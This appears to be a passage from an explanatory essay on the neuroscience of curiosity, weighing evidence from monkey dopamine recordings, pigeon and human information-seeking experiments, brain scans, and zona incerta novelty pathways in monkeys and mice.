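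The monkeys were choosing where to go, if only with their eyes, and the experimenters had placed the targets at random on the left and right. The monkeys preferred to get the information sooner, which a simple wish for as much information as possible doesn't explain. By the time the water arrived, the monkey knew its size whichever target it had picked, so both options provided the same 0.693 nats in total. An agent that added up its information without discounting would have had no preference.

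Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka then recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Such neurons typically fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse, which is close to the bracketed term in the temporal-difference rule. The researchers selected cells that responded this way to water. Many of these cells also fired more for the informative target than for the random one when each appeared alone.

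The response also varied with the monkeys' preferences. It was stronger in the monkey that almost always chose information. In the other monkey, it was stronger on days when that monkey chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44), while the response to water had no such correlation.

*Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) reviews evidence that some dopamine neurons signal unpleasant or alerting events as well as rewards. A general alerting signal is unlikely to explain the firing here, because the random target was just as visible as the informative one and could suppress firing. The link between firing and preference also suggests that the neurons signal value. But recording a neuron can't show that its firing caused the choice.

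It is also unclear what the monkeys valued. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their experiment doesn't settle this, and they discuss explanations much like those for the starlings' preference for early news. One is that the monkey enjoys good news more than it minds bad news. Suppose the symbol for a big drink is worth 10 to it, the symbol for a small drink 2 and a meaningless symbol 5. The informative target is then worth 6 on average, so the monkey will choose it even if it doesn't care about information.

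### What animals and people give up

The monkeys got the same water whichever target they chose. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites this experiment as evidence that monkeys will give up reward for information, but the experiment shows only that they preferred the informative target, not how much they would give up to get it.

In other experiments, animals had to give up a reward to get information. Nagel cites a study in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice for useless information about chance outcomes. In 2009 Cassandra Gipson and colleagues found that pigeons preferred a key that led to food half the time to one that led to food three quarters of the time. Only the first key was followed by a colour that showed whether food was coming. Over 100 choices, a bird that always picked the first key would get about 50 meals instead of 75. Like the starlings that gave up food for early news,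 these pigeons lost something they needed, whereas an animal that merely stays a long time in one place may not.

Still, the pigeon's sacrifice doesn't establish what it wanted. A colour that reveals whether food is coming removes 0.500 nats of uncertainty if the chance of food was 20%, and the same amount if it was 80%. A bird that wanted information should value the two signals equally, but one that wanted good news has no reason to. Inês Fortes and colleagues reported in 2016 that pigeons disregard bad news in these experiments. If so, pigeons are attracted to the colour that signals food, and the information is incidental.

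According to *To know or not to know?*, both monkeys and people want advance information more when they are more uncertain, and they use similar calculations to judge how uncertain they are. This makes it less likely that monkeys seek information only because they like good news.

People have more than one motive for wanting such news. Suppose you will receive two prizes, one between 100 and 200 points and the other between 290 and 310, and you may look at one of them now. If you only wanted to know your total, you would look at the first, because that would leave the total uncertain by only 20 points, compared with 100 if you looked at the second. But you might look at the second if you wanted to savour the larger prize.

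When 257 people faced choices like this, about half tended to look at prizes that were more uncertain and at prizes that were worth more. Another 17% cared only about uncertainty and 18% only about value. Looking didn't affect what anyone won. In a version with losses instead of prizes, 140 people tended to look at the smaller loss, as they would if they preferred not to dwell on the larger one.

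Ninety people then chose between lotteries where they could give up points to see the result early. They gave up only a few, with a median of about 27 points when prizes could be as high as 500. Their preferences about which prize to look at had been much stronger when looking was free.

A preference for savouring is a problem for the claim that people want information as such. It fits better with the claim that they want a reward, since they savour the money. *The value of what's to come* reports brain recordings that support the savouring explanation. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasure that a model predicted people would take in waiting, separately from the value of the reward itself. Midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons responded when news changed how much pleasure people had to look forward to.

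Savouring can't explain every case. A person who wants to know how a magician made a coin vanish has no prize to look forward to except the explanation. Lau and colleagues (2020), as described by Murayama, used magic tricks for this reason. They showed people tricks and pictures of food, then offered them gambles. Winners would see how the trick worked or eat the food, and losers risked an electric shock. People accepted some gambles to learn how a trick worked, though knowing this was of no practical use to them.

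This is strong evidence that they valued the explanation, at least for a moment. But accepting a small risk once doesn't show how much food or money they would have given up for it. Someone might also gamble because a laboratory shock is mildly exciting. If people accepted more gambles for a puzzling trick than for an obvious one at the same risk, the excitement of the shock couldn't explain the difference.

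### What a shared region can show

Lau and colleagues also scanned people's brains. Curiosity about the tricks and hunger for the food were both associated with activity in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. That activity was in turn associated with people's decisions to take the risk. Murayama treats these findings, together with scans of people who were curious about trivia or saw an ambiguous picture resolved, as support for a common process of reward learning.

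Brain scans from studies with novel pictures suggest the same. In *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, symbols that predicted new images produced more midbrain activity than symbols that predicted familiar ones, as symbols that predict money also do. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that a model with a bonus for new options best predicted people's choices in a game with rewards, and that the size of the bonus was associated with activity in the striatum. In such a game, however, a new option may also bring a larger reward.

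Overlapping activity in a brain scan is weak evidence of a common cause. Each point in the image combines the activity of very many neurons, so one group could respond to food and a neighbouring group to curiosity. Both motives could also begin elsewhere and meet in the striatum because the brain prepares to act on either one there.

A 2015 study by Tommy Blanchard and colleagues shows that such a separation is possible. Monkeys gave up water to see the outcome of a gamble early, and chose as if they had added the value of the information to the value of the water. But neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region often linked to value, represented the two independently and showed no general tendency to combine them. The monkeys must have weighed information against water somehow, but a scan of that region could have suggested a single shared value even though its neurons represented the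 two separately.

Single-neuron recordings, like those of Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, avoid this difficulty because the same cell responded to both water and information. But the information was always about water. To say that dopamine neurons also encode the value of information unrelated to water would be a larger claim.

### Another route to novelty

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, tested something close to that claim. Four monkeys saw a familiar pattern appear on one side of a screen. When they looked at the pattern, it was replaced by a picture, which was new to them for some patterns and familiar for others. The monkeys received the same juice at the same time whatever they looked at, and the new pictures did not help with later rewards.

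All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new pictures. The patterns were familiar, so the monkeys were responding to a prediction of novelty. The three monkeys given a direct choice also preferred the pattern that would produce a new picture. These eye movements came before the picture appeared, so unlike time spent staring at new pictures, they can't be explained as lingering.

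Some neurons in the zona incerta, a small area beneath the thalamus, predicted the new pictures. One such cell became more active as the monkey was about to look at a pattern that would bring up something new, and its activity was higher when the pattern was on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Dopamine neurons responded to unexpected juice but on average didn't distinguish the patterns that led to new pictures from the others, and neither did neurons in the lateral habenula, which inhibits dopamine neurons.

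Weak electrical stimulation of the zona incerta made the monkeys shift their gaze more readily, and inactivating the area reduced novelty seeking. Interventions like these are better evidence of a cause than a recording or a scan.

Studies of mice support this. Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found that inhibitory neurons in the medial zona incerta are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. Input from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, signals the start of exploration, and the animal's motivation to investigate alters how the zona incerta responds. *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that switching these pathways on or off changed the more complex kinds of investigation but not the simplest. *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior* (Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues, 2024) found that a pathway from the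 medial zona incerta to a brainstem area that controls movement promotes exploration in male mice.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since the monkeys in one wanted information about a drink and those in the other wanted to see a new picture. Together, they make it unlikely that a single dopamine signal accounts for everything people call curiosity. The scans of people anticipating new images are harder to reconcile with Ogasawara and colleagues' results. One possible explanation for the difference is that a scan picks up activity in a whole region, including cells that don't signal reward. Another is that novelty mattered in the people's task but was useless to the monkeys.

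The monkeys may have sought novelty because seeing something new was rewarding in a way that these dopamine neurons don't signal. They had learned during training which patterns led to new pictures, and something must have made them act on what they learned. The researchers varied novelty and held juice constant, which rules out a difference in expected juice but not a reward from novelty itself.

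Some evidence suggests that activity in the zona incerta is itself rewarding. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that stimulating inhibitory neurons there made mice poke their noses into a port more often and prefer the side of the cage where they received the stimulation. The stimulation also made mice eat in binges. A brain manipulation that an animal approaches and works for is a reward by the definition in *Seeking motivation and reward*. A route that bypasses dopamine neurons may therefore still involve wanting.

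The zona incerta also isn't limited to novelty. Wilt, Magnard and colleagues (2025), in *Zona incerta*, review its role in several kinds of behaviour, including eating and drinking, which researchers were already studying there in the 1970s. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* raises a more basic doubt, because it found that the inhibitory neurons in mice became active when the animal moved, whether it was exploring or pursuing a goal, but their activity didn't indicate the direction of movement. Damaging or controlling these neurons changed how the mice moved but had little effect on how well they performed.

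If the area mainly regulates movement, inactivating it might reduce novelty seeking by making the animal slower to act. Two findings from Ogasawara and colleagues count against this as a full explanation for the monkeys. The neurons responded differently to patterns that called for the same eye movement but led to different pictures, and their activity depended on which side the pattern was on. The mouse recordings may also come from other parts of the area, which contains several kinds of cell.

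*The zona incerta in control of novelty* (2022) suggests how the two routes might work together. The zona incerta connects strongly to brainstem areas that control action and to areas that learn the value of actions. An animal could therefore turn towards something new before it had attached any value to it, and learn from the result whether to turn that way again. Experimenters could test this by blocking dopamine signals while a monkey sees a set of unfamiliar patterns. If the monkey still came to look sooner at the patterns that lead to new pictures, it would have learned where to find novelty without the dopamine signals it uses to learn where to find juice.
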